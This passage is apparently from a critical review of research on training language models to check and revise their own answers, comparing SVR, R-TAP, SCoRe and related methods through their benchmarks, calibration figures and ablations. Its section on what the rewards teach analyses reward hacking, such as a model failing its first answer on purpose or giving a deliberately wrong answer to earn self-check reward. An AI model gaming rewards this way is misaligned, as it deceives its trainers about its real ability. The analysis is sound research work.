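About a third of the answers that SVR chose to stop on were wrong. These premature stops make up 68% of all its errors.

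The remaining errors come from questions that ran to the limit of ten cycles, and every question that reached the tenth cycle ended with a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues don't mention this, but it follows from their results, because on every benchmark the share of questions that ran to the limit equals the share of errors that were not premature stops. SVR also lost very few right answers. It produced a right answer to 57.1% of questions in at least one cycle and returned a right answer to 56.3%.

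Almost all of SVR's mistakes are wrong answers that it accepted with high confidence. These lower its score by up to 29.9 points, while right answers that it sent back and then lost lower it by 0.8. The first figure is an upper limit because further cycles would not have corrected all of those errors. Even so, low confidence is a far more reliable sign of a wrong answer than high confidence is of a right one.

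### Why Countdown is different

A Countdown answer is an equation, and checking that it uses the given numbers and reaches the target takes a few steps of arithmetic. MinervaMath has university-level science and mathematics problems, where checking an answer often means solving the problem again. The contrast between 5.8% and 53.3% fits Stav and colleagues' finding that revision helped more where answers were easier to check.

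The models' training differed too, not just how easy the answers were to check. Chen and colleagues trained one model on Countdown itself, whereas the model they used for MinervaMath had trained on competition mathematics. But the GSM8K model had also trained on the kind of problem it was tested on, and its AUROC was 0.505, no better than chance. It stopped on every question, after 1.12 cycles on average, so it was approving nearly every answer. Training on the right kind of problem is therefore not enough to make confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, although the Countdown model had almost seven times as many training problems.

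Grading may explain part of the MinervaMath result. The grading program accepts a number only if it is within 0.00001 of the reference answer or matches it in some other form. In science problems, a correct answer that is rounded differently could fail this test and count as a confident error.

The AUROC figures also need care, because Chen and colleagues computed them over every cycle the loop ran. A question that ran for ten cycles counts ten times as much as one that stopped after the first. On AIME26, 12 of the 30 problems ran to the ten-cycle limit and supplied 120 of the roughly 190 answers, and all or nearly all of those 120 were wrong. The model solved six of the 30 problems. The AUROC of 0.750 on AIME26 is therefore very weak evidence that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

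The average of 0.659 is lower than the 0.70 that Kim and Kang found for stated confidence in five models that had no special training for it. Kim and Kang used different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the training made confidence worse, but 0.659 is disappointing for a score designed to control a loop.

SVR's scores are even worse as probabilities. A model that wrote 0.5 after every answer would have a Brier score of 0.25. SVR averages 0.271 and does worse than 0.25 on three of the seven benchmarks. Its poor calibration is less surprising because SVR's reward favours exaggerated scores.

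### Why the best threshold was in the middle

Of the ten thresholds that Chen and colleagues tried, 0.85 gave the highest average accuracy. They explain that a lower threshold accepts more wrong answers, while a higher one sends back right answers that a later cycle may replace with wrong ones. The loop can then stop on the wrong replacement, so a higher threshold can increase premature stops. Raising the threshold to 0.90 increased premature stops from 29.9% to 31.2% of questions.

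The reasoning is sound, but the data only weakly support it. More than half of the fall in average accuracy between 0.85 and 0.90 comes from five AIME26 problems, because that small benchmark counts for a seventh of the average. If each of the 3,835 problems counts equally, accuracy barely peaks, at 69.9% for the 0.85 threshold and between 68.2% and 69.1% for the other nine.

The threshold also had almost no effect on when the loop stopped. SVR stopped early on 84.8% of questions at a threshold of 0.50 and on 84.3% at 0.95, and the average number of cycles was 2.99 and 2.97, respectively. Nearly every answer that the model marks Correct must therefore also get a confidence of 0.95 or more. The reward encourages this by pushing high scores towards 1.

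SVR's adjustable threshold therefore gives users very little control. They could not get fewer premature stops by raising it from 0.50 to 0.95, even if they were willing to run more cycles.

### Verdict alone and confidence alone

Chen and colleagues also trained one version of SVR that wrote only a verdict and another that wrote only a confidence score.

| Version | Average accuracy | Average cycles | Stopped early (%) | Stopped early and wrong (%) |
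|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.563 | 2.99 | 86.3 | 29.9 |
| Verdict only | 0.529 | 2.99 | 85.2 | 32.3 |
| Confidence only | 0.482 | 5.99 | 57.8 | 20.4 |

The paper concludes that the verdict and the confidence score complement each other. But if the confidence score hardly affects when the full version stops, not having it at that point can't explain most of the verdict-only version's loss in performance. With a threshold of 0.50, the full version comes close to stopping on the verdict alone, and it scores 0.542. The rest of the gap presumably comes from training, where having to write a confidence score, and earning reward for a good one, may also improve the verdict. Each version was trained only once, and the verdict-only version scored slightly higher on MATH500, AMC23 and OlympiadBench.

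The confidence-only version had the fewest premature stops, but only because it stopped less often. About 35% of its early stops were wrong, the same share as in the full version.

The 0.85 threshold also put that version at a disadvantage. Without a verdict, the reward keeps only the Brier part, which favours calibrated probabilities, and 0.85 is much stricter for those than for exaggerated ones. A fair comparison would have used a lower threshold. But if the probabilities had been calibrated, at most 15% of the answers it stopped on would have been wrong. The model remained very overconfident even though its confidence reward was only for calibration.

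### Swapping the scorer in R-TAP

In R-TAP, a bad confidence score would do its damage during training, by rewarding the wrong trajectories. Lee and colleagues tested their Confidence Generator by replacing it with four other ways of estimating confidence and training Phi-4-reasoning-plus again with each:

| Source of confidence | Average accuracy (%) | OmniMath (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.7 | 81.9 |
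| Scores adjusted to reduce calibration error | 73.3 | 85.7 |
| Semantic entropy (how far sampled answers differ in meaning) | 73.5 | 86.5 |
| A special "I don't know" token | 74.0 | 87.2 |
| Repeated reflection by the model on its answers | 74.9 | 87.5 |
| Confidence Generator | 75.8 | 86.2 |

Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that their generator is the best of the five. But the comparison measures the trained model's accuracy, which depends on much more than the quality of the confidence score. Measuring how well each estimator ranks right answers above wrong ones would test the claim directly.

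The evidence is weak even as a comparison of accuracy. The generator's largest lead over the runner-up is 3.0 points on HMMT, much less than the original model's scores varied between runs. On OmniMath, where scores varied much less, three of the four alternatives did better than the generator. With the image-and-text model Skywork-R1V2-38B, the generator's average lead over repeated reflection was only 0.3 points.

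All five estimators raised the average by at least 3.6 points, and the best raised it only 2.5 points more than the worst. Either they all rank answers about equally well, or much of R-TAP's gain doesn't depend on how well the confidence score ranks answers.

### Training for better confidence

In SVR, Chen and colleagues directly tested whether training on calibration helps by removing the Brier part of the reward and keeping everything else. The average Brier score worsened from 0.271 to 0.289, premature stops rose from 29.9% to 33.8% of questions, and accuracy fell from 0.563 to 0.536. These effects are modest. Two more training runs of the complete method stopped prematurely on 32.6% and 32.0% of questions, so chance could explain much of the increase in premature stops. The drop in accuracy is more convincing, because even the worst of the three complete runs scored 0.551.

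*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) takes a more promising approach. The model reasons and answers as usual, then writes a critique of its answer and a verdict on it, a step called post-thinking. It first learns to imitate critiques by a stronger model. For mathematics, reinforcement learning then rewards the verdict with 1 point if it matches the answer's true label, 0 if it doesn't, and a small penalty if there is no readable verdict.

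Tan and colleagues found that the imitation stage needed equal numbers of good and bad examples. Otherwise the model always gave the more common label as its verdict, whatever it had written. SVR's GSM8K model, which approved nearly everything, seems to have the same problem. SVR's reward doesn't balance the two labels, and most of the model's answers were right from the start.

They also tested the verdicts on several answers to the same question, which is a harder test than most of those above. A score can reach a respectable AUROC across a whole benchmark just by being low on hard questions and high on easy ones. Such a score is useful for choosing which questions get another cycle, but not for judging whether the third answer to a question is better than the second. When an eight-billion-parameter model sampled eight answers per question and used its own verdicts to choose among them,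 accuracy was 2.0 to 8.6 points higher than the average of the eight, depending on the benchmark. Weighting a majority vote by the verdicts added 0.7 to 2.6 points to an ordinary vote. The verdicts therefore add some information, but not much, to what agreement between answers provides.

In a further experiment, the model wrote a confidence score and could decline to answer when the score was low. On benchmarks unlike its training data, accuracy on the questions it answered improved by 5 points on average while it still answered 90% of them. By declining alone, a model that is right 60% of the time would gain at most 6.7 points at that rate, and only if every answer it withheld were wrong. A 5-point gain would thus require nearly perfect detection of wrong answers, so some of it probably came from better answers, which post-thinking also produced in Tan and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

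## What do the rewards teach?

A model can earn the highest reward through behaviour its designers didn't want. A reward for correcting errors can also go to a model that gets its first answer right and leaves it alone, which is harmless. But a badly built reward can favour a model that gives a poor first answer and then improves on it, or one whose wrong answers get high confidence scores. Researchers call this reward hacking. They can find out what a reward teaches by working out which behaviour earns the most, then checking the result against experiments that leave out part of the reward.

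### SCoRe's two stages

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduced SCoRe, a method from Google DeepMind. The model answers a question, reads an instruction saying its solution might contain an error, and answers again. The instruction is the same whether or not the first answer was right.

Kumar and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own attempts and corrections. One fine-tuned version got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting the new mistakes it made. This supports the doubt about Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, in which the mistakes came from other models. Another version, whose training data also included right answers left unchanged, changed none of 500 test answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

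Reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct second answer had much the same result. Both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon learned to keep its first answer most of the time. On the training problems, giving the best possible first answer and repeating it earns the same reward as correcting a poor one.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. Stage one rewards right second answers, while a strong penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's. The model can't earn more by improving its first answer, so it has to improve on it. Stage two relaxes the penalty, rewards both answers, and adds a bonus to the second answer's reward:

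$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 10. A repair therefore receives a bonus of 10, and damage receives a penalty of 10.

These are the results on 500 competition mathematics problems. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Version | First answer right (%) | Second answer right (%) | Repaired (%) | Damaged (%) |
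|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Original model, Self-Refine prompts | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8 | 59.4 | not given | not given |
| SCoRe without stage one | 59.2 | 61.4 | not given | not given |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | not given | not given |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

On mathematics, the original model's accuracy fell 11.2 points between its first and second answers, while the SCoRe-trained model's rose 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The share of wrong answers corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%, but the trained model had fewer wrong first answers to correct. The training mostly taught the model to keep its right answers, and different prompts had already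 achieved much of that without training.

The programming results are better evidence of repair. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe raised its accuracy from 52.4% on the first answer to 64.6% on the second. It fixed 25 programs and broke 5, while the original model fixed 13 and broke 8. The set is small, but the gain here came mainly from fixing errors.

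SCoRe has no stopping rule, so the model answers every question a second time. Kumar and colleagues also didn't train think-then-answer models. Their results show that a reward can teach a model to correct some of its errors, but not whether a model can choose which answers to correct.

### Why SCoRe's bonus doesn't pay for failing first

A bonus of 10 looks dangerous once one adds up the rewards for both answers:

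| First answer, second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second, with bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If training maximised the total reward, a model that could solve a question on its first attempt would receive 2 for doing so, but 11 for giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it.

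Kumar and colleagues avoid this by crediting each answer only with its own reward, as they explain in an appendix. The tokens of the first answer receive a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever comes next, so the model gains no reward by getting the first answer wrong.

This rule also makes the bonus less special than it looks. By the time the model writes its second answer, the first is settled. A right second answer then earns 11 more than a wrong one in either case: 1 against −10 after a right first answer, and 11 against 0 after a wrong one. All that depends on the first answer is a constant $k$, which applies to every possible second answer $y$. Such a constant has no effect on the average update, because

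$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[k\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] = k\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0$$

The probabilities $p_\theta(y)$ always sum to 1, so pushing all of them up equally changes nothing. On average, the bonus just makes the second answer count eleven times as much as the first, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as a reward for progress. It doesn't favour repairing a wrong answer over keeping a right one. Removing it lowered the score on the second answer by 1.8 points, or nine problems.

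The crediting rule matters a lot with a bonus this large. Suppose the first answer also got a fraction $\gamma$ of the second answer's reward. For a given second answer, being right the first time would then be worth $1 - \gamma\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues tried $\gamma = 0.8$ with $\alpha = 1$, which makes it worth 0.2, and the model again stopped changing its answers. With the same $\gamma$ and $\alpha = 10$, it would be worth −7, so the reward would favour a wrong first answer. They don't report a run with those settings.

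### What R-TAP pays for

R-TAP gives one total reward to a whole trajectory, so it lacks SCoRe's protection. Its safeguard is to give a correct first answer the full confidence-increase reward, even though there is no earlier cycle to compare it with. If that reward were 0, a confident correct first answer would earn one point less than a correct third answer reached with rising confidence, which would encourage the model to start with a worse answer.

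With the rule in place, the two confidence rewards give the same amount for both trajectories, and only the length penalty directly favours being right at once. Starting with a wrong answer is also riskier, because the model may not find the right one in time. If each later cycle corrected 20% of wrong answers, the model would still be wrong about half the time after three more cycles and would lose the correctness reward. Its confidence might also fall at some step, which would reduce the increase reward. A correct, confident first answer is therefore rewarded most, and correcting an error comes second.

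The correctness reward is too easy to earn on questions that the model can't solve on its first attempt. A program cuts each trajectory at its first correct answer, so any trajectory with a correct answer somewhere in its four cycles earns the reward. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model could always earn it by trying each option in turn. In actual use, no program cuts the trajectory, so the model has to recognise the right answer and stop there. The final-confidence reward comes closest to teaching this, because it depends on whether the Confidence Generator rates the last answer as correct.

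The results of Lee and colleagues' ablations (training runs with one component removed) are consistent with this interpretation. The table gives each model's average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Version | Phi-4-reasoning-plus (%) | Skywork-R1V2-38B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.7 | 62.2 |
| Full R-TAP | 75.8 | 69.2 |
| Without the increase reward | 73.9 | 67.9 |
| Without the final-confidence reward | 72.3 | 65.4 |
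| Without the correctness reward | 54.1 | 48.7 |

Only the increase reward depends on improvement between cycles, and it contributes the least, adding 1.9 points for the text model and 1.3 for the image-and-text model. The final-confidence reward adds 3.5 and 3.8 points, respectively. On OmniMath, where scores vary least between runs, removing the increase reward lowered the score by 1.1 points and removing the final-confidence reward lowered it by 2.2, so both effects are probably real.

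The most striking result is in the last row, where a model trained on confidence without a correctness reward ended up far worse than the model Lee and colleagues started with. They print an average of 56.1 for the text model, but the five scores they list average 54.1, and the drop is large either way. By their description, the generator was learning from correctness labels throughout, but it clearly wasn't good enough to stand in for the correct answers. They don't report the confidence scores from that run, so we can't tell whether confidence rose as accuracy fell. Reassuringly, in the full version the correctness reward rose during training along with both confidence rewards.

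They never removed the length penalty, so we don't know whether the model would have drifted towards poor first answers without it.

Lee and colleagues also don't report a run without either confidence reward, which would show what R-TAP's multi-cycle training achieves with correctness alone. The nearest substitute is a run limited to one cycle, where the increase reward is always 1. They list 58 hours of training for it, yet its scores equal the original model's to the decimal on all five benchmarks. The same is true of the image-and-text model. They probably copied the original scores into those rows, in which case there is no one-cycle control.

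### What SVR pays for

Ignoring length, the solution term in SVR's reward averages as follows for each possible path:

| First two answers | Third answer right | Third answer wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Wrong, right | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Right, wrong | 0.50 | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.53 |

The rewards for paths that end in a right answer are sensibly ordered, so the model never earns more by failing first. But it can't learn much from that order, because training updates only the third output, when the first two answers are already fixed. The last column shows how much reward still depends on that output. SVR does reward correcting a wrong answer (0.53), but it rewards keeping a right one about a third more (0.70).

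The first two answers still add noise. If one trajectory changes a right answer to a wrong one at the end (reward 0.50) and another for the same question corrects an error at the end (reward 0.33), training favours the output that introduced the error. This noise should roughly cancel over many samples, as the constant in SCoRe's bonus does, but the mathematics model trained on only 7,500 problems, once each, which may be too few.

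The model could also cheat on the self-check by giving a deliberately wrong answer and marking it Incorrect with a confidence of 0, which earns the full 0.70 for recognising an error. The solution term is large enough to make a real attempt earn more. If the previous answer was wrong and the model has a probability $p$ of getting the next one right, a real attempt marked Incorrect with confidence $p$ earns at least $0.4p + 0.5p^2$ more in that cycle than a deliberate mistake.

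### What happened when parts of SVR's reward were missing

Chen and colleagues retrained SVR without various parts of the self-check reward:

| Part removed | Average accuracy | Average cycles | Stopped early and wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.563 | 2.99 | 29.9 |
| Calibration | 0.536 | 3.11 | 33.8 |
| Overconfidence penalty | 0.518 | 3.07 | 33.8 |
| Stop readiness | 0.494 | 3.83 | 28.6 |
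| The whole self-check reward | 0.528 | 3.13 | 30.2 |

Without a reward for accurate self-checks, SVR still scored 0.528, compared with 0.420 for the original model in one attempt. About three quarters of the gain therefore doesn't depend on that reward, although the loop still used the self-check to decide when to stop.

Removing only the stop-readiness part did more harm than removing everything, because it discouraged the model from approving answers. Without that part, the model earns nothing extra for marking a right answer Correct but is still penalised for marking a wrong one Correct. A model that maximised this reward would mark every answer Incorrect, and the loop would never stop early. The GSM8K model behaved this way on half of the questions, approving no answer in ten cycles, and its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 48.6%. GSM8K accounts for about two thirds of the fall in average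 accuracy.

With the overconfidence penalty, a model maximises its expected reward by stopping when its answer has at least a 79% chance of being right. Without the penalty, that threshold drops to about 65%. On Countdown, premature stops rose from 5.8% to 25.1% of questions without the penalty, and accuracy fell from 83.9% to 72.2%.

The model trained on competition mathematics behaved almost the same after either change. On MATH500 it stopped early on 90.8% of questions with the full reward and on 91.0% without stop readiness, although removing stop readiness should have made it stop early much less often. The reward seems to have had little effect on its self-check, which may be one reason it so often stops prematurely. Chen and colleagues trained each reduced version only once, so small differences could be noise, but the changes on GSM8K and Countdown are far too large for that.

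No experiment removed the change term, the part of the reward function that rewards correcting a wrong answer and penalises spoiling a right one, so none shows whether rewarding corrections made them more common. There is some evidence that the penalty didn't teach the model well enough to keep its right answers. When Chen and colleagues forced a second cycle on every question, average accuracy fell from 0.449 to 0.405, even though keeping a right answer earns the highest reward.

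### Training a model together with its scorer

R-TAP's final-confidence reward depends on the Confidence Generator's score and not on whether the answer is right. That makes it easier to exploit than a reward that compares the score with the label. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, use the safer kind in a method called IPoET. A separate network, the estimator, reads each response and gives it a confidence $s$. Apart from a term for format, the language model's reward is

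$$z - (s - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A high score on a wrong answer now lowers the reward.

Even so, accuracy fell when they trained the model and the estimator at the same time. It held up when they alternated between the two, keeping one fixed while training the other. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

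| | Starting model | Joint training | Alternating training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA (%) | 62.2 | 60.5 | 63.3 |
| Accuracy on six other benchmarks (%) | 62.3 | 58.4 | 62.3 |
| AUROC on HotpotQA | 0.757 | 0.773 | 0.800 |
| AUROC on six other benchmarks | 0.724 | 0.737 | 0.738 |

The starting model's AUROC comes from an estimator trained on its responses. Joint training made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the answers got worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model's responses kept changing as the estimator learned from them, so the model was trained with an estimator that lagged behind its current responses.

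R-TAP is closer to joint training because it updates both networks on every batch. Its accuracy still rose, so joint training isn't always harmful. Xu and colleagues also tested single answers rather than loops. Alternating training doesn't always protect accuracy either. When Xu and colleagues used it to train the same Qwen model on mathematics instead, the model's accuracy on other subjects fell from 52.9% to 50.9%.

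Too much training can also make the estimator less accurate outside its training data. As it kept training on the same HotpotQA data, its Brier score kept improving on those examples but worsened from 0.184 to 0.258 on other benchmarks. R-TAP's generator gets new responses with each batch, which should help, but Lee and colleagues don't report how well it scores responses to questions outside the training data.

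Xu and colleagues also report a result that counts against both designs. An estimator based on the model's internal activity separated right from wrong answers much better than the confidence the model had learned to state in words, with AUROCs of 0.757 versus 0.596 on HotpotQA and 0.862 versus 0.625 on mathematics. SVR relies on stated confidence, and R-TAP discards its scorer before use, so neither has a score from such an estimator when it decides whether to stop.

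### Rising confidence without a confidence reward

Training can make a model more confident even when nothing rewards confidence. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a small Qwen model answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds, without labels or rewards. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 56.7% and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704. But average confidence, which they had calibrated at the start, ended 4.9 points above accuracy.

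Accuracy fell most on the most confident answers, from 86.7% to 80.0% for the top fifth. A loop that stopped only on answers like these would stop on a wrong one 20% of the time instead of 13%. Rescaling all the confidence scores would correct their average level but not this problem, because it would leave their order almost unchanged.

In theory, a model that trains on exact samples of its own output shouldn't become more confident on average, because of the same cancellation as in SCoRe's bonus. Sumit and colleagues traced the rise in confidence to two common shortcuts. They had trained on each answer twice and sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together make up 95% of the probability. When they removed both shortcuts, the model's token probabilities stayed about as spread out as before.

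R-TAP uses both shortcuts, sampling with the same 95% limit and running 12 rounds of updates on each batch. This could matter because an R-TAP model decides when to stop using only its own token probabilities, and training that sharpens them could make it more confident in a wrong answer. But reinforcement learning also makes outputs that score below average less likely, which fine-tuning on a model's own answers doesn't do, so the effect may be weaker or absent in R-TAP. Lee and colleagues don't report the model's confidence in its wrong answers before and after training, which would settle the question.

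## Do later attempts fix errors, or do first attempts improve?

R-TAP raises the average score of its main test model by 6.1 points, and SVR raises its model's by 14.3. These gains could come from repairs in later cycles, from better first answers, or from the extra training, which might have helped even a model that never looped. To tell these explanations apart, we need the trained model's first-cycle accuracy and the accuracy of a comparison model trained on the same questions without the loop. Chen and colleagues report both for SVR, but Lee and colleagues report only the comparison model's accuracy for R-TAP.

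### R-TAP with one to four cycles

Lee and colleagues tested R-TAP at different recursion depths, meaning the maximum number of cycles. They also list scores at each depth for the original Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

| Maximum cycles | Original model, average accuracy (%) | R-TAP, average accuracy (%) | R-TAP, tokens per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.7 | | |
| 2 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 9,259 |
| 3 | 71.2 | 74.9 | 6,127 |
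| 4 | 72.5 | 75.8 | 4,379 |

Some of these averages differ by up to 0.6 points from the mean of their five benchmark scores, but the pattern is the same with either figure.

Each row of the R-TAP column appears to be a separately trained model, since training took 42 hours at a depth of two, 34 at three and 28 at four. The column therefore shows that training with more cycles produces a better model, but it doesn't show that a model's fourth answer is better than its second.

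The original model's column is harder to interpret. That model normally stops after one answer, and Lee and colleagues don't explain how they made it continue or which of its answers they graded. If they graded the last one, further cycles added 2.8 points without any R-TAP training, which would be better than most earlier attempts to make models revise their answers by prompting. If they stopped at the first correct answer, as they do in training, the score could only rise with more cycles. The rise on OmniMath, from 81.9% to 83.6%, is too large to be chance, so its meaning depends on which answer they graded.

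### Does the extra training explain R-TAP's gain?

The obvious control is a model trained on the same data for only one cycle. Lee and colleagues' main one-cycle run can't serve as this control because its scores duplicate the original model's. But they also list one-cycle runs in which the model generated fewer trajectories per question.

| Trajectories per question in training | One cycle (%) | Four cycles (%) |
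|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.2 | 74.4 |
| 8 | 69.0 | 75.2 |

The gap is 6.2 points in both rows. Both one-cycle scores are slightly below the original model's 69.7%, so training on the new data without a loop apparently didn't help. The image-and-text model Skywork-R1V2-38B shows the same pattern, with gaps of 6.9 and 7.0 points.

If these runs used the same data, extra training alone probably doesn't explain R-TAP's gain, and training with several cycles does make a difference. The neighbouring row contains copied scores, so the rest of the table should be read with some caution. Even a completely reliable control of this kind wouldn't show whether the better model corrects its answers or gets more of them right on the first attempt.

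### Shorter outputs and fewer "Oops"

The four-cycle R-TAP model writes an average of 4,379 tokens per question, compared with 14,510 for the original model, so longer reasoning can't explain R-TAP's higher scores. Cutting a model's reasoning this much usually lowers its accuracy. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled how long a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reasoned about AIME problems. The model solved 46.5% of the problems with 4,000 tokens and 55.8% with 12,000.

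But a model that answers correctly the first time and stops would also write less. A model that often looped would write more unless its cycles became very short. An average of 4,379 tokens could mean one cycle of that length or three cycles of about 1,460 each. Four cycles would fit only if they were shortened, since at the original length they would take about 58,000 tokens and the limit was 32,768. The length penalty in the reward also favours shorter outputs.

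The printed solution to the HMMT problem goes through three cycles in about 250 words. It is much shorter than the average output, so it is a poor guide to what the model usually does.

Lee and colleagues also counted phrases like "Oops", which they treat as a measure of erroneous reasoning. The count fell from 15.7 to 5.6 per output, and it fell faster in training when the model had more cycles. However, the outputs shrank proportionally more, so the text model's rate of such phrases rose from 1.08 per thousand tokens in the original model to 1.28 in the R-TAP model. The image-and-text model's rate fell by about 16%.

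The count would be a weak measure of errors even without this problem. "Oops" marks an error that the model has detected and is often about to fix, as in the flower puzzle, where the word comes just before the correct answer. The count misses errors that the model never detects. Fewer of these phrases could therefore mean fewer errors, fewer repairs, or both.

The connection is weak in Lee and colleagues' own comparisons. When they tested a method called Self-Verification on the same text model, its outputs contained 17.5 such phrases on average, compared with 15.7 for the original model, but its accuracy was 3.1 points higher. Reflexion had the highest count, 18.9, and was also more accurate than the original model.

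In their appendix, Lee and colleagues say that R-TAP learns "a more stable single-sample reasoning policy" and that it discourages unnecessary self-corrections. That sounds like a model with better first attempts, although in their introduction they present R-TAP as a way for a model to revisit and improve its reasoning.

The R-TAP paper doesn't report first-cycle accuracy, how many answers were repaired or damaged, or how many cycles the trained model uses. These three results would settle the question. The only direct evidence of repair is the two printed examples. A simple test would be to cut the existing outputs after the first answer and grade them again. If accuracy stayed near 75.8%, R-TAP would mainly have improved first attempts. If it dropped towards 69.7%, later cycles would account for most of the gain.

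### Where SVR's gain comes from

Chen and colleagues do report first-cycle accuracy, so we can split SVR's gain into two parts. The fifth column below compares the trained model's first answer with the original model's. The last column compares the answer the loop returned with the trained model's first answer.

| Benchmark | Original model | SVR, first cycle | SVR, full loop | Gain from first answers (points) | Gain from later cycles (points) |
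|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.529 | 0.667 | 0.839 | +13.8 | +17.2 |
| GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.798 | 0.813 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| MATH500 | 0.564 | 0.578 | 0.676 | +1.4 | +9.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.316 | 0.319 | 0.417 | +0.3 | +9.8 |
| MinervaMath | 0.364 | 0.401 | 0.449 | +3.7 | +4.8 |
| AMC23 | 0.325 | 0.350 | 0.550 | +2.5 | +20.0 |
| AIME26 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.200 | −3.3 | +16.7 |
| Average | 0.420 | 0.449 | 0.563 | +2.9 | +11.4 |

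Later cycles account for about 80% of the average gain. The small contests inflate that share, since the 16.7 points on AIME26 represent only five problems. If all 3,835 problems count equally, first answers contribute 4.9 points and later cycles contribute 8.7, which is still most of the gain.

Extra training can't explain the last column, because the first and last answers come from the same trained models. It doesn't seem to explain much of the rest either, since ordinary GRPO on the same questions, with one answer per output, averaged 0.427, only 0.7 points above the original model.

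This result depends on the stopping rule, because the same models never averaged more than 0.450 without it. A forced second cycle lowered accuracy from 0.798 to 0.682 on GSM8K and from 0.578 to 0.452 on MATH500.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version with a single cycle, keeping the self-check and the parts of the reward that apply to one answer. It averaged 0.471, better than the first cycle of the full version. That makes sense because full SVR training never directly reinforces first answers. The one-cycle version was 4.6 points better on MATH500 but 5.6 points worse on Countdown.

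For someone deciding whether to train a loop, the fairer estimate of its benefit is therefore 9.2 points (0.563 minus 0.471). On GSM8K the difference is only four problems out of 1,319. Chen and colleagues trained the one-cycle version once and don't say whether it generated as many outputs per question in training as the full version, which generated 24.

### Right answers found and lost

GSM8K shows what happens when the loop can't stop. Chen and colleagues ran all ten cycles on every question and checked each answer:

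- 79.8% of first answers were right.
- 92.5% of questions had a right answer in at least one cycle.
- 73.6% of tenth answers were right.

SVR's model thus found the right answer at some point to 63% of the questions it first got wrong. But it ended with a wrong answer to 18.9% of all questions after getting them right earlier. It changed its answers readily but couldn't reliably keep the better one, whereas the models Kang and colleagues studied nearly always kept their answer within a single response.

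Some of these changes are clearly repairs of complete answers. In normal use, SVR stopped on a wrong answer to 18.7% of GSM8K questions. Those answers were complete, because an output that runs out of space can't stop the loop. In the ten-cycle run, only 7.5% of questions never received a right answer. After allowing for the few right answers that came before the stop, about 10.5% of questions, or nearly 140 problems, had a complete wrong answer that the model approved but would have replaced with a right one had it continued. This estimate assumes that the two runs were identical up to the stopping point, which is only roughly true.

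A later SVR cycle is closer to a fresh attempt than to a revision, so a right answer somewhere in ten cycles doesn't prove that the model found its mistake.

### Do later cycles just give the model more room?

Much of SVR's repair may result from limits on output length rather than from corrected reasoning. Chen and colleagues set tight limits on each output and count an output with no readable answer as wrong. If the model runs out of tokens halfway through a good solution, the first cycle counts as an error. If a shorter second attempt then succeeds, it counts as a repair even if the original reasoning contained no mistake.

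Chen and colleagues don't report how often outputs reached the limit, but their token counts give an indication:

| Benchmark | Output limit (tokens) | Average tokens per cycle, including the prompt | Gain from later cycles (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 800 | 1,290 | 17.2 |
| AIME26 | 3,072 | 3,720 | 16.7 |
| AMC23 | 2,048 | 2,320 | 20.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 4,096 | 4,330 | 9.8 |
| MATH500 | 2,048 | 2,070 | 9.8 |
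| MinervaMath | 3,072 | 2,220 | 4.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,200 | 910 | 1.5 |

The averages can exceed the limit because they include the prompt. In later cycles, the prompt contains the instructions, the problem and part of the previous output, which probably total 600 to 800 tokens on AIME26. That leaves about 3,000 tokens for the average output, almost exactly the limit.

The five benchmarks where the average exceeds the limit also gain the most from later cycles. Harder problems could produce the same pattern, since they need longer solutions and leave more errors to fix. But the verdicts are more direct evidence that outputs ran out of space.

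Chen and colleagues report verdict accuracy, the share of Correct and Incorrect verdicts that matched the truth. It excludes Unsure, which the program also records when it finds no verdict. On all seven benchmarks, verdict accuracy is within 0.3 points of the share of early stops that were right. On AIME26, the loop stopped early on 18 problems and was right on six, and both figures are 33.3%. On MATH500, it was right on 338 of 454 early stops, and both figures are 74.4%.

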